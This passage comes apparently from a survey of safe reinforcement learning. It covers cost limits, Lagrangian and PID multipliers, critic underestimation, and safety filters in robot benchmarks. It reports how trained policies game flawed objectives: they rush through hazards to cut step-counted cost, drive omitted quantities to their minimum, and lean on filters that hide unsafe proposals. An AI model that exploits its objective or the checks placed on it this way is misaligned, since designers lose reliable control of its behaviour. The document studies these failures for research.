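| Walker2dVel | *36.11* | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.36 | **0.81** | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
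| Number below | 0 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Number near | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Number above | 26 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13 |

PPO exceeds the limit on all 26 tasks, so reward and cost conflict in them, as the theorem requires. On the navigation tasks, the constrained algorithms lower the median ratio from 5.24 to about 1.08. This is close to what we would expect from the theorem, but individual results vary widely. Of the 160 constrained entries for navigation, 53 are below the limit, 34 are near it and 73 are above it.

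Most policies that ended below the cost limit performed the task poorly. A robot that barely moves runs into few hazards, so its cost stays low. In 47 of the 53 entries below the limit, the policy earned less than half of PPO's reward, compared with 48 of the other 107. On DoggoGoal1, three algorithms finished at zero cost, with rewards of 2.00, 0.13 and 0.14, against 43.10 for PPO.

The Circle tasks lean the other way, with 27 of 40 entries above the limit and only three below. Their reward function shows why a robot would press against the line. At position (x, y) with velocity v, the robot earns

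v·(−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|),

where r is the radius of the circle, and it pays a cost of 1 whenever |x| exceeds a set value. Say r is 1.5 meters and the robot passes the point (x, 0), moving parallel to the line at 1 meter per second. At x = 1.0 it earns 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. At x = 1.1 it earns 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. Every centimeter toward the line adds reward until the robot crosses it, so the best policy with zero cost runs right along the line, much like the shortest path around a disc. A small steering error then produces unsafe steps. This may be part of the reason why so many of these policies exceed the limit, though the table can't separate steering errors from deliberate shortcuts that training found worthwhile.

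### Speed limits

On the velocity tasks, the median ratio is only 0.56. Ji and colleagues report that all the constrained algorithms stayed within the limit on these tasks. Each algorithm's average over the six tasks is within the limit, but four of the 48 individual results exceed it. The worst is TRPO-Lag on the simulated humanoid, with a ratio of 2.38.

These robots can walk and run, so incompetence explains their unused allowance less well than it does for navigation. A likelier reason is that using more of it adds very little reward. On AntVel, PPO earned 5,900 with 944 steps over the threshold, while TRPO-Lag earned 3,157 with fewer than 4. That is a difference of about 2.9 units of reward per unsafe step, or 0.09 percent of TRPO-Lag's total. On PointGoal1, the figure is 0.29 units per step, which is 1.5 percent of the total and about 16 times as much in relative terms. CUP used 94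 percent of its allowance on AntVel, more than six times as much as TRPO-Lag, and earned only 4 percent more. Noise in training can easily outweigh such a small incentive to use up the last few steps.

The published tables list rewards and costs but not speeds, so they can't show directly whether the robots run just under the threshold. On AntVel, seven of the eight constrained algorithms earned between 51 and 55 percent of PPO's reward, although their costs differed a lot. Because reward rises with speed, these policies probably run at similar speeds, and their shared threshold is the obvious explanation. But a robot has zero cost whether it runs at 80 or 99 percent of the threshold, so we would need measured speeds to know how much margin is left.

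### Why the Lagrange multiplier overshoots

The multiplier λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit d, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to d. λ is then too high, and the penalty pushes the cost well below the limit. λ falls until the cost is back up at d, and by then it is too low. Stooke and colleagues recognized this as integral control, an engineering method in which a controller responds to the sum of past errors. They saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. When they trained Doggo on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

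A simplified model reproduces the pattern. Let e be the excess of cost over the limit, and let λ* be the multiplier at which the cost would stay put. Suppose training changes the cost at a rate proportional to how far λ is from λ*, so that de/dt = −k(λ − λ*), and the multiplier follows dλ/dt = ηe. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

d²e/dt² = −kη·e,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The cost swings above and below the limit indefinitely. A larger η makes the swings both shorter and smaller, each in proportion to 1/√η.

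Stooke and colleagues found the same on DoggoGoal2, where raising the multiplier's learning rate made the cost oscillations shrink and eventually vanish, but also lowered the reward. The multiplier jumped between extremes, which left the policy little chance to keep learning its task. Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation, which seems to contradict this. Both may be right if the cost holds steady while the multiplier oscillates.

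Some of the scatter among the Lagrangian methods in the table could come from training runs ending at different points in such a swing. Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lag's cost was far above or far below the limit for more of training than CPO's was.

The multiplier can also stay too high for a long time. In a separate set of velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues split each robot's joints among several policies that learn together. With no constraint, one such Ant exceeded the speed threshold for 894 steps per episode, 869 over the limit of 25. The cost can't go below zero, so it can never be more than 25 under the limit. A plain update changes the multiplier in proportion to the gap between cost and limit, so one update at a cost of 894 takes about 35 updates at zero cost to undo. The Lagrangian method for these teams (MAPPO-Lag) used no more than about 2 percent of the allowance on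 six of eight tasks, as one would expect if the multiplier rose early and training ended before it came back down.

### Damping the multiplier

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose comes from the same branch of engineering. A PID controller responds to the current error (P, for proportional), to the sum of past errors (I, for integral) and to the rate of change (D, for derivative). Their multiplier is

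λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D),

where e = J_c − d, I is the running sum of e, which never goes below zero, and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the simplified model, the proportional term adds friction:

d²e/dt² + kK_P·de/dt + kK_I·e = 0.

On DoggoButton1 they compared K_P = 0 with K_P = 1, both with K_I = 0.01. Suppose the limit is 200 and the cost drops from 240 to 220 to 200 over three updates, with the running sum starting at zero. The integral term alone gives multipliers of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so the penalty is at its highest when the cost arrives at the limit. With the proportional term they are 40.4, 20.6 and 0.6. The penalty is now strongest at the start and nearly gone by the time the cost reaches 200. (This leaves out the smoothing that Stooke and colleagues applied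 to noisy costs.)

A large multiplier λ would make the updates to the network too large, so the researchers divide the objective by 1 + λ. This gives cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ). In the example, the weight on cost falls from 98 percent to 95 percent and then to 38 percent.

The proportional term damped the oscillations on DoggoButton1 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the rise in cost before it reached the limit, which the ordinary method cannot do.

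The results in SafePO were worse. CPPO-PID, the same idea built on PPO, ended near the limit on only four of 26 tasks, compared with six for PPO-Lag, and above it on nine, compared with six. Ji and colleagues found that it was far above the limit less often during training, but this steadier training did not reliably yield a final policy close to the limit. The reason may be that the damping was weaker relative to the noise, since they used a proportional gain of 0.1 instead of 1 and a limit of 25 instead of 200.

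### Methods that only ask for feasibility

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the small policy change that most improves reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. PCPO first takes a step that improves reward, then projects the resulting policy back within the limit. Switching methods such as CRPO (not in the table) are simpler. They improve reward while the cost is within the limit and reduce cost when it is not.

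All of these check an inequality. As Fan and colleagues point out, a policy with cost far below the limit d and a policy exactly at the limit both pass. The check does not move the first policy toward d, but optimizing reward may, because steps that improve reward often raise cost as well.

PCPO's results are the most divided, with only two entries near the limit, 14 below it and 10 above it. Ji and colleagues observe that its average costs and rewards are both lower than CPO's. These methods are supposed to keep costs within the limit, so the entries above it need another explanation. CPO uses local approximations to predict the effect of an update, and Ji and colleagues note that these sometimes lead to bad updates. Noisy cost estimates can also make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit.

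### How much to trust a single entry

Any one ratio in the table is uncertain. Ji and colleagues averaged ten evaluation runs with several random seeds, and costs vary widely between episodes. If one episode in ten has a cost of 139 and the others about 6, roughly as with Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policies for PointGoal1, the standard deviation is 40, and an average of 30 episodes will typically be off by about 7. That error is 0.3 on the table's scale, enough to move a ratio from one group to the next. The counts and medians are more reliable than any single ratio.

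How close a policy ends up to the limit also depends on the implementation. Ji and colleagues ran CPO on PointGoal1 in three libraries, and the ratio of cost to limit was 1.10 in SafePO, 1.99 in OpenAI's original code and 2.05 in the third. For PPO-Lag on the same task, the ratio was above the limit in SafePO, at 1.50, and below it in OpenAI's code, at 0.77. CPO's ratio was much lower in SafePO than in OpenAI's code on all four navigation tasks in this comparison. In 2019, Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods, and the implementation may partly explain this.

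Such differences appear even without a constraint. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a second library from the same Peking University group, with dozens of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Its developers compared the library's unconstrained algorithms with those in two established libraries. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, PPO's average reward was 3,507 in OmniSafe, 5,075 in Stable-Baselines3 and 6,299 in Tianshou. A policy's final cost therefore depends on details of the training code that are unrelated to how the constraint is formulated.

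### Training that aims for the limit

In 2026, Fan and colleagues used OmniSafe to test their boundary-seeking method on PointGoal1. Each update combines two parts. The first follows the reward gradient after removing any component that would change the cost. The second moves the cost toward the limit d from above or below, in proportion to the remaining gap. The two-route policy has only one adjustable number, p, so any change that affects its reward also affects its cost, and only the second part remains. At p = 0.2 the cost is 16 and the update raises p, while at p = 0.7 the cost is 31 and the update lowers it. By contrast, a Lagrange multiplier that has fallen to zero cannot push the cost up.

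The boundary-seeking method kept its cost near the limit. Two competitors, CRPO and ESPO, earned less reward and settled at costs well below the limit. ESPO combines the gradients of reward and cost according to the angle between them. The one-sided check explains why nothing held CRPO's cost at the limit. It doesn't explain why the cost stayed so far below, because a switching method keeps improving reward as long as its policy is feasible, and on this task more reward usually comes with more cost.

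The experiment covers a single task in a preprint, and Fan and colleagues say it doesn't establish a general ranking of methods. The comparison is also limited because it leaves out RCPO, CPPO-PID, TRPO-Lag and CPO, which all ended within 2.5 units of the limit of 25 in the SafePO results for the same task. Fan and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, no one in the field had explicitly reported the distance between final cost and limit before. It may well be new as a named measure, but anyone can calculate it from Safety-Gymnasium's ratios.

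Deliberately seeking the limit makes the robot less safe for no benefit if the limit is so loose that the best policy would stay below it. When the reward and cost gradients point in opposing directions, as for a robot that steers badly, the second part of the update lowers the reward while raising the cost toward d, in effect encouraging unsafe steps. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the implied penalty on cost can be negative during training, and they prove that it ends up at zero or above only if the final policy is also a local optimum among all policies within the limit.

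### Is ending at the limit a fault?

A designer who sets d = 25 accepts an average of 25 unsafe steps. A policy that ends at that limit has done what the designer asked, and its cost is evidence that the optimizer works. Stooke and colleagues describe the limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain". Their controller holds the cost at the limit during training, so a ratio of cost to limit close to 1 is little evidence of what the policy would do under a different training rule.

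These robots also get no direct information about the cost limit. In Safety-Gymnasium, the Point robot's sensors measure acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic field, and its simulated lidar detects its surroundings. It observes neither the limit nor the cost so far, so under Lagrangian training the policy learns only which movements bring more reward than penalty at the current penalty weight.

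The more common problem in the table is that policies exceeded the cost limit. On the navigation tasks, 87 of the 160 constrained policies did so, some only slightly, and the extra cost did not always bring more reward. On RacecarGoal1, CPO earned a reward of 13.30 at a cost of 64.5, while TRPO-Lag earned 13.40 at a cost of 19.2. An ideal optimizer would not have stopped at CPO's policy, because slightly more reward was possible at less than a third of the cost. CPO's result therefore reflects poor training rather than exploitation of the constraint.

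To find out how far the limit determines the final cost, researchers would have to train the same robot on the same task with several values of d. Stooke and colleagues did this with four limits on DoggoButton1, but the SafePO tables use a limit of 25 throughout. Until there are more such tests, a designer who would be unhappy with an average of 25 unsafe steps should set a lower limit and then measure the finished policy's cost over many episodes, since it could easily be twice the limit.

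## How policies exploit what the cost function leaves out

The ratio of cost to limit shows how much of the permitted cost a policy uses, but not how well the cost function measures danger. If two ways of driving are equally dangerous but one has a lower cost, training favors that one, and the policy can use the difference to earn more reward while staying within the limit. A policy can therefore meet its limit through behavior whose danger the cost function underestimates. It can also appear to meet the limit because the training algorithm has underestimated the cost.

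### What a count of unsafe steps misses

Suppose a forbidden zone is 0.4 meters across and the robot takes a step every 0.02 seconds. At 0.5 meters per second it moves 1 centimeter per step, so crossing the zone takes 40 steps and incurs a cost of 40. At 1 meter per second the cost falls to 20, even though the robot has four times the kinetic energy and would do far more damage to anything it hit.

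The two-route robot from the earlier sections also had a crossing cost of 40. With a limit of 25, it could take the straight route in only five episodes out of eight. If it drove through the circle twice as fast, it could take that route every time and stay 5 units under the limit.

The reward usually favors speed as well. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot receives a reward of β(D_last − D_now) at each step, where D is its distance from the goal and β is a constant. The total for one approach is the same at any speed, but a faster robot reaches more goals in an episode. A robot that slows down near hazards therefore collects less reward, and it also incurs more cost if it clips a hazard anyway.

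Ray and colleagues used costs of 0 or 1 per step in all the Safety Gym benchmark tasks, so the arithmetic applies to them directly. The documentation for the newer suite, Safety-Gymnasium, gives the hazard cost as a weight multiplied by the robot's depth inside the circle, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also describes the Goal task's cost as proportional to depth. But the costs that Ji and colleagues published don't fit this formula. On RacecarGoal1, where only the hazards carry a cost, their unconstrained policy averaged 106 per episode. With a hazard radius of 0.2 meters and a weight of 1, the formula gives at most 0.2 per step, so the robot would have had to spend more than half the episode at the exact center of a hazard. Ji and colleagues almost certainly counted unsafe steps instead.

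A depth-based cost would still give the robot an incentive to speed. A robot that crosses the middle of the zone has an average depth of 0.1 meters, so its total cost is 4 at the lower speed and 2 at the higher one. To remove this incentive, the designer has to include speed in the cost. If the cost of each unsafe step is v, the speed in meters per second, the total is 20 at either speed. If it is v², the totals are 10 at the lower speed and 20 at the higher one. If it is v³, they are 5 and 20, the same fourfold ratio as the robot's kinetic energy at the two speeds.

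The effect is only a prediction from the arithmetic, because the benchmark tables don't report speeds. It would be easy to test by training the same robot once with a plain cost and once with a speed-weighted cost, and recording its speed inside and outside the hazards each time. The effect may be small on tasks where the reward already pushes the robot to its top speed everywhere.

Counting steps also assigns a low cost to brief, violent events. Driving through a hazard may take dozens of steps, while knocking into a fragile object can take only one or two. Safety Gym has both hazards and vases, which are small blocks that represent fragile objects. Ray and colleagues put all of a task's safety requirements into one constraint in which any unsafe step counts as 1, so hitting a vase while inside a hazard adds no more cost in that step than either would alone. The simulator also reports a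 separate cost for each kind of object, so a designer could set separate limits.

Speed limits have a similar gap, because in the velocity tasks a step slightly above the threshold incurs the same cost as a step far above it. If reward grows with speed, a policy earns the most reward from 25 unsafe steps by moving as fast as it can during them. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) keeps this kind of cost for speed, for contact between a restricted limb and the ground, and for leaving the permitted area, but the cost for its height constraint grows as the robot rises further above the threshold.

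Designers sometimes accept such gaps because the stricter alternative makes training fail. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated arm must reach a goal among pillars. The pillars have no physical body, so the end of the arm can pass through one and still reach the goal, with a penalty for each step inside. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a policy without an extra term for keeping away from the pillars ended up colliding every time. The researchers therefore let the arm continue after a collision. They also apply a penalty of 0.05 for every step of the episode, which discourages long detours and further encourages passing through a pillar quickly.

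### Bad episodes inside a good average

Because an expected-cost limit allows some very bad episodes, designers sometimes limit those directly. A chance constraint bounds the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level C:

P(Σ c_t ≥ C) ≤ δ.

A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth in Tetteh and Fleming's check.

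A chance constraint limits how often an episode's cost reaches a threshold, but not how far the cost rises beyond it. For example, a constraint might allow no more than 5 percent of episodes to reach a cost of 50. A policy with a cost of 49 in 95 percent of episodes and 900 in the rest satisfies this constraint, although its average cost is about 92. Once an episode has reached 50, further unsafe steps don't affect the constraint, so maximizing reward favors policies that concentrate their worst behavior in the permitted 5 percent. A CVaR constraint at the same level would limit the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes, which is 900 for this policy.

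Rare harms are also hard to learn from. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) tests this with a Safety Gym robot that, while inside a hazard, is penalized only with some small probability p at each step. In one version a large hazard blocks the straight path, and in another several small ones surround the goal. If p is 0.01 and a crossing takes 20 steps, 82 percent of crossings bring no penalty. A batch of ten crossings has a 13 percent chance of containing no penalties, and an algorithm trained on such a batch would learn only that crossing saves time. The paper's method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates rare, large events from limited data. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the theory to navigation and speed-limit tasks.

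A risk-sensitive policy does not necessarily avoid every hazard. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) trains a wheeled robot among ten restricted regions and ten obstacles, and notes that the best policy may still enter some of them because its task is to minimize the summed cost.

The strictest option is a constraint that must hold at every step of every possible episode. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues call this a state-wise constrained Markov decision process in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024). The policy can no longer make up for a violation in one step or episode by behaving safely in another. As with a safety filter, an action is feasible only if it also leaves a way to avoid later violations.

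Theile and colleagues first train a network to generate feasible actions, using a model of which actions are feasible. They then train a second policy to choose among those actions for reward. If the first network were perfect, the second could ignore the constraints. They don't claim to guarantee that the constraints will be met, since the feasibility model may be wrong. They tested the method on a robot arm among obstacles and on a vehicle that moves at constant speed. They report that it outperformed Lagrangian training and a method that replaces each infeasible action with the nearest feasible one.

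An ordinary cost limit of zero should have the same effect, but *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that constrained methods still produced violations in Safety Gym under that limit. With a limit of 0.5, the two methods tested brought the average cost down to 0.5. The paper argues that the form of the cost function matters, because a 0-or-1 cost gives the policy no warning of a near miss.

### Errors in the cost estimate

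The discussion so far has assumed that the training algorithm has access to the true cost of each policy. Many algorithms instead estimate it with a second network, the cost critic, which predicts the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state. Off-policy algorithms train the critic on stored data from earlier versions of the policy. This greatly reduces the amount of new experience needed, but the current policy may visit states or take actions that the stored data barely covers, and the critic's predictions for these are unreliable.

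*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why these errors tend to make a policy look safer than it is. Whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, the update shifts the policy toward actions with low predicted cost. Even if the critic's errors average to zero across all actions, the action with the lowest prediction is likely to be one whose cost the critic has underestimated.

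Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 26 and the limit is 25. The critic's error on each is independently +5 or −5 with equal probability. The policy picks the action with the lower prediction, which is 21 in three cases out of four and 31 in the fourth. The average prediction for the chosen action is 23.5, which is within the limit, although its true cost is 26. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is 21 in all but one case out of 1,024. The average underestimate therefore grows as the policy searches more actions for the lowest predicted cost.

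The error can also spread to earlier states. The critic learns by adding the cost of one step to its own prediction for the next state, so underestimating the next state's cost also lowers the predictions for the states that lead to it.

Wu and colleagues point out that errors do more harm in cost estimates than in reward estimates. If every reward prediction is too high by the same amount, the policy still ranks its actions correctly. But the algorithm compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit. If the limit lies between 23 and 27, and the algorithm predicts a cost of 23 when the true cost is 27, it lowers the multiplier when it should raise it, and the next policy update penalizes cost less.

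One test of this used SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm Soft Actor-Critic. It compared the critic's cost predictions during training with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. On both tasks shown, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did poorly at satisfying the constraint.

Their correction trains several critics on the same data from different starting weights and uses

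corrected cost = mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

If four critics predict costs of 18, 22, 24 and 28, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 3.6. The corrected cost is the mean plus k standard deviations. With k = 0.5 it is 24.8, just within a limit of 25. With k = 2 it is 30.2, and the algorithm treats the policy as unsafe. The correction penalizes actions whose costs are uncertain, so the policy gains less when one critic underestimates a cost.

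The correction alone would leave some of the allowance unused. Wu and colleagues also replace the multiplier λ in the policy update with max(0, λ + c(Q − d)), where Q is the corrected cost and c is a positive constant. This has the same form as the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added to damp oscillations. As the policy settles, new data concentrates on the situations it encounters, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the correction shrinks. In Wu and colleagues' tests on two tasks, the cost during training became steadier and moved closer to the limit.

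The full method, CAL, earned more reward from little data than three off-policy competitors on Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks. One competitor, WCSAC, limits CVaR instead of the expected cost. When Wu and colleagues set k to zero, violations rose considerably, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the policy never learned to satisfy the limit. This is good evidence that correcting for underestimation reduces violations. Setting k too high reduced the reward.

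The correction works only where the critics disagree. If none of them was trained on data from a hazard, they may all predict a cost near zero, so the standard deviation adds almost nothing. Something like this may have happened on PointButton2, where the corrected prediction did not overestimate the cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare on this task and therefore harder to learn.

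Later papers still treat underestimation as an unsolved problem. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the poor safety of most off-policy methods to it and argues that the field lacks a principled way to control costs while a robot explores. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the same argument about constrained methods in general. It proposes keeping a memory of high-cost regions and adding an extra cost when the policy moves back toward them.

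### Quantities with no cost at all

A cost function can also omit a kind of harm entirely. Each PointGoal1 room contains a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, and neither does hitting the pillar in PointPush1. If going around the vase takes longer than pushing it aside, the reward and cost together favor pushing it aside, and the policy's published cost will not include the collision.

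In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes, each with a minimum value, and assume that the designer prefers more of every one. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the possible states s are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases strictly with each attribute. The robot maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the others. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

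If an omitted attribute is still above its minimum, the robot has not maximized the proxy. Lowering that attribute slightly doesn't affect the proxy, but it frees resources that the robot can use to increase an attribute the proxy does include, which raises the proxy.

For example, let x be a delivery robot's speed, y its distance from people and z its motor life, with x + y + z ≤ 10 and none below zero. If the robot maximizes √x + √y, which leaves out z, the result is x = y = 5 and z = 0.

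Whether the designer ends up worse off depends on how bad it is for the omitted attribute, z, to reach its minimum. If the designer's true utility is √x + √y + √z and all three attributes started at 2, utility rises from 4.24 to 4.47, though 5.48 was possible. If the true utility is log x + log y + log z, utility falls without bound as z approaches zero. The theorem guarantees that the omitted attribute reaches its extreme value, but proving that this is disastrous requires further assumptions.

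This result complements the one about cost limits. Optimization pushes a quantity with a binding limit to that limit, but it can push a quantity that appears in neither the reward nor the cost all the way to its physical minimum. The assumption that attributes compete is strong for robots. A steadier gait might be both faster and easier on the motors, in which case training for speed would protect the motors by accident. Training may also stop long before a quantity reaches its physical minimum.

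Better training could make an incomplete objective more dangerous. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They trained policies on flawed rewards while varying network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable policies often earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true one.

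In one traffic test, the policy controlled a car that was about to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged, but larger ones left the car stopped on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. Some such changes in behavior came abruptly as capability increased, so tests on a weaker policy would have given little warning.

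These experiments changed the reward and did not involve a robot with a cost limit, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in robotics. The cost critic's errors also support the mechanism, since a wider search finds larger errors. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), from the game company Ubisoft, similarly argues that specifying rewards correctly becomes more critical as agents become more capable.

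But greater skill can also make it easier to earn reward safely. *CRAX* includes tasks in which more refined strategies earn more reward within the same cost budget. On these tasks, a better policy has less need to exploit the cost function, although it will still do so if that adds reward.

### Can richer or learned costs close the gaps?

The obvious reply is to write a better cost function. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) replaced the 0-or-1 hazard cost with a smooth one,

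cost = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(0.2 − d_h))),

where d_h is the distance to the nearest hazard. If we measure from the center of a hazard with a radius of 0.2 meters, the cost is 0.88 at the center, 0.5 at the rim and 0.27 ten centimeters outside it. The policy now gets a warning before it enters the hazard, and staying further away lowers the cost.

Under the smooth cost, one step at the center adds about as much cost as 3.3 steps ten centimeters outside the rim, so a policy can offset a deep crossing by staying farther away the rest of the time. The cost is also still summed over steps, so the policy still has an incentive to cross quickly. Each added term fixes a gap the designer already knows about, and a later section covers what happens when designers repeat this process many times.

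Simple costs are easier to specify, however, which is why Ubisoft restricts its method to costs of 0 or 1. A limit on such a cost is a share of time, such as 2.5 percent, whereas a limit of 25 units on the smooth cost could mean about 28 steps at the center of a hazard or 93 steps near its rim.

AutoCost, a method by He and colleagues, searches automatically for an extra cost to add to the original one. They report that policies trained this way reached zero violations in their Safety Gym tests. This is good evidence that a richer cost can help a policy obey a rule the designer has already written. It doesn't show that the search would find a harm the original cost leaves out, because they measured violations only by that cost.

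Ray and colleagues considered the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They replied that designers can learn costs from human data, as they can rewards. They also conjectured that a learned constraint would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) trained an expert policy with the true hazard cost and recorded its acceleration, its velocity and its readings of nearby hazards. They then used a decision tree to find rules describing the ranges of values that the expert stayed within. They assigned a cost of 1 to anything outside those ranges and trained a new policy on its task under that cost. They also removed rules that the new policy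 rarely broke during training.

On the task where the tree had learned its rules, the new policy came close to the expert in both reward and true cost. The rules transferred poorly between tasks. When the Point robot learned to push a box under rules from the Goal task, its true cost was 54.5, compared with 26.2 under rules from the Push task. For the Car robot, the figures were 48.7 and 24.6. Rules from Push made the Point robot so cautious on Goal that its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Baert and colleagues conclude that the Goal rules were too lenient for Push and the Push rules were too restrictive for Goal.

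The hazards play the same role in both tasks, so this should have been an easy case for Ray and colleagues' conjecture. Transfer between robots on the same task worked better, but unevenly. With rules from the Car's Goal task, the Point robot earned a reward of 12.2, close to its usual 13.9, but its true cost rose from 27.9 to 41.0.

Removing rarely broken rules may make the problem worse. A rule can go unbroken because breaking it doesn't increase the reward on the current task, but it might on a different task.

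The experiment also can't show whether demonstrations would reveal a harm that the cost function omits, because the expert was a policy trained on Safety Gym's count of unsafe steps. If the expert had learned to rush through hazards because of that count, the tree would have learned that rushing was normal. Velocity is among the recorded features, so a tree could in principle learn that robots should slow down near a hazard, but only from demonstrators who do.

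## What policies learn when a safety filter corrects them during training

A safety filter corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, so the robot has no allowance of safety violations to use up and can't reduce its total by rushing through a forbidden zone. But a policy trained with a filter learns only from what the robot does after each correction, so it can keep proposing unsafe actions throughout training, and the designer may not notice until someone removes the filter.

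### Why training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals

If a robot is 0.5 meters from a wall and its control barrier function (CBF) filter has a constant α of 2 per second, the filter lets it approach at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 meter per second. Velocity toward the wall is negative here. If the policy proposes −1 m/s, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. If it proposes −3 or −10 m/s, the filter changes the proposal to −1 m/s. All three proposals lead to the same motion and the same reward, so the reward does not favor the safe proposal during training.

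The robot stays safe as long as the filter is on, but it can get close to the wall. If the policy keeps proposing −3 m/s, the robot moves at the highest speed the filter allows at each moment, and its distance from the wall shrinks as 0.5e^(−2t), reaching 0.07 meters after one second. Without the filter, the robot would hit the wall in a sixth of a second.

Exploration can make the proposals more extreme. Algorithms such as PPO add random noise to the policy's actions during training to try out alternatives. Suppose the reward increases with speed toward the wall and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the average proposal is right at the limit of 1 m/s, half of the samples are slower and the filter cuts the rest to 1 m/s, so the robot averages only 0.80 m/s. If the average proposal is 2 m/s, almost every sample exceeds the limit and the robot averages 0.996 m/s. Training therefore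 favors proposals well above the limit, because the noise then rarely slows the robot down.

The filter also keeps collisions out of the training data, so the policy gets no negative reward for a collision and no practice at recovering from the states that the filter prevents.

### Spacecraft docking and an upright pendulum

The largest study of filter dependence comes from aerospace. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation, using ten random seeds for each of 88 setups. They then tested every policy 100 times, both with and without a filter.

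In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from another and has to come within 20 meters of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that gets stricter as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 meters to 0.24 m/s at 20 meters. The policy earns reward for getting closer, and training discounts later rewards, so the policy has an incentive to exceed the limit.

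The clearest case of dependence involved PPO and a filter that simulates a backup controller and hands control to it when the policy's action would leave no safe way out. In the two-dimensional version of the task, policies trained this way docked in 92 percent of tests with the filter and 34 percent without it. When Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every step in which the filter intervened, the success rate fell to 73 percent with the filter and rose to 46 percent without it. In three dimensions the same penalty worked much better, with success rates of 89 percent with the filter and 92 percent without it.

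A policy can also depend on the filter even when removing it barely changes the success rate. A different filter checked the state against a precomputed safe set. Policies trained with this filter but no penalty docked in 85 percent of tests with the filter on and 83 percent with it off. But with it off, they broke a safety constraint in 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. They still reached the target, but moved much too fast on the way. Policies trained with the penalty docked in 89 percent of tests with the filter off, and broke a constraint in about one step per episode.

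Policies trained on the pendulum task depended very little on the filter. The task is to keep a pendulum upright, within 1 radian of vertical. PPO policies trained with the filter scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether the filter was on or off, and it never intervened in the final tests where it was on. The reward falls with the square of the angle, so the best policy stays near vertical, where the constraint is not active and there are no corrections for the policy to depend on.

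The exception was a set of runs in which Hamilton and colleagues recorded the filter's action in the training data in place of the policy's own proposal, hoping that the policy would learn to copy it. PPO policies trained on the pendulum this way scored 851 with the filter and 307 without it. The filter intervened in 28 of 200 steps, and without it the pendulum passed the limit after 65 steps on average. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that this is a bad idea for on-policy algorithms such as PPO because they have to learn from actions the current policy chose. An off-policy algorithm can treat the filter as an expert and learn from its actions.

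Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence on the filter is partly a matter of chance, since some random seeds produced it and others did not. They point to the larger standard deviations in the tests without the filter. For success rate, this is weak evidence, because the standard deviation they report, 0.47, is that of any yes-or-no result that averages 0.34, whether or not the seeds differ. The standard deviation in total reward is more informative, because it rose from 0.39 with the filter to 15.39 without it.

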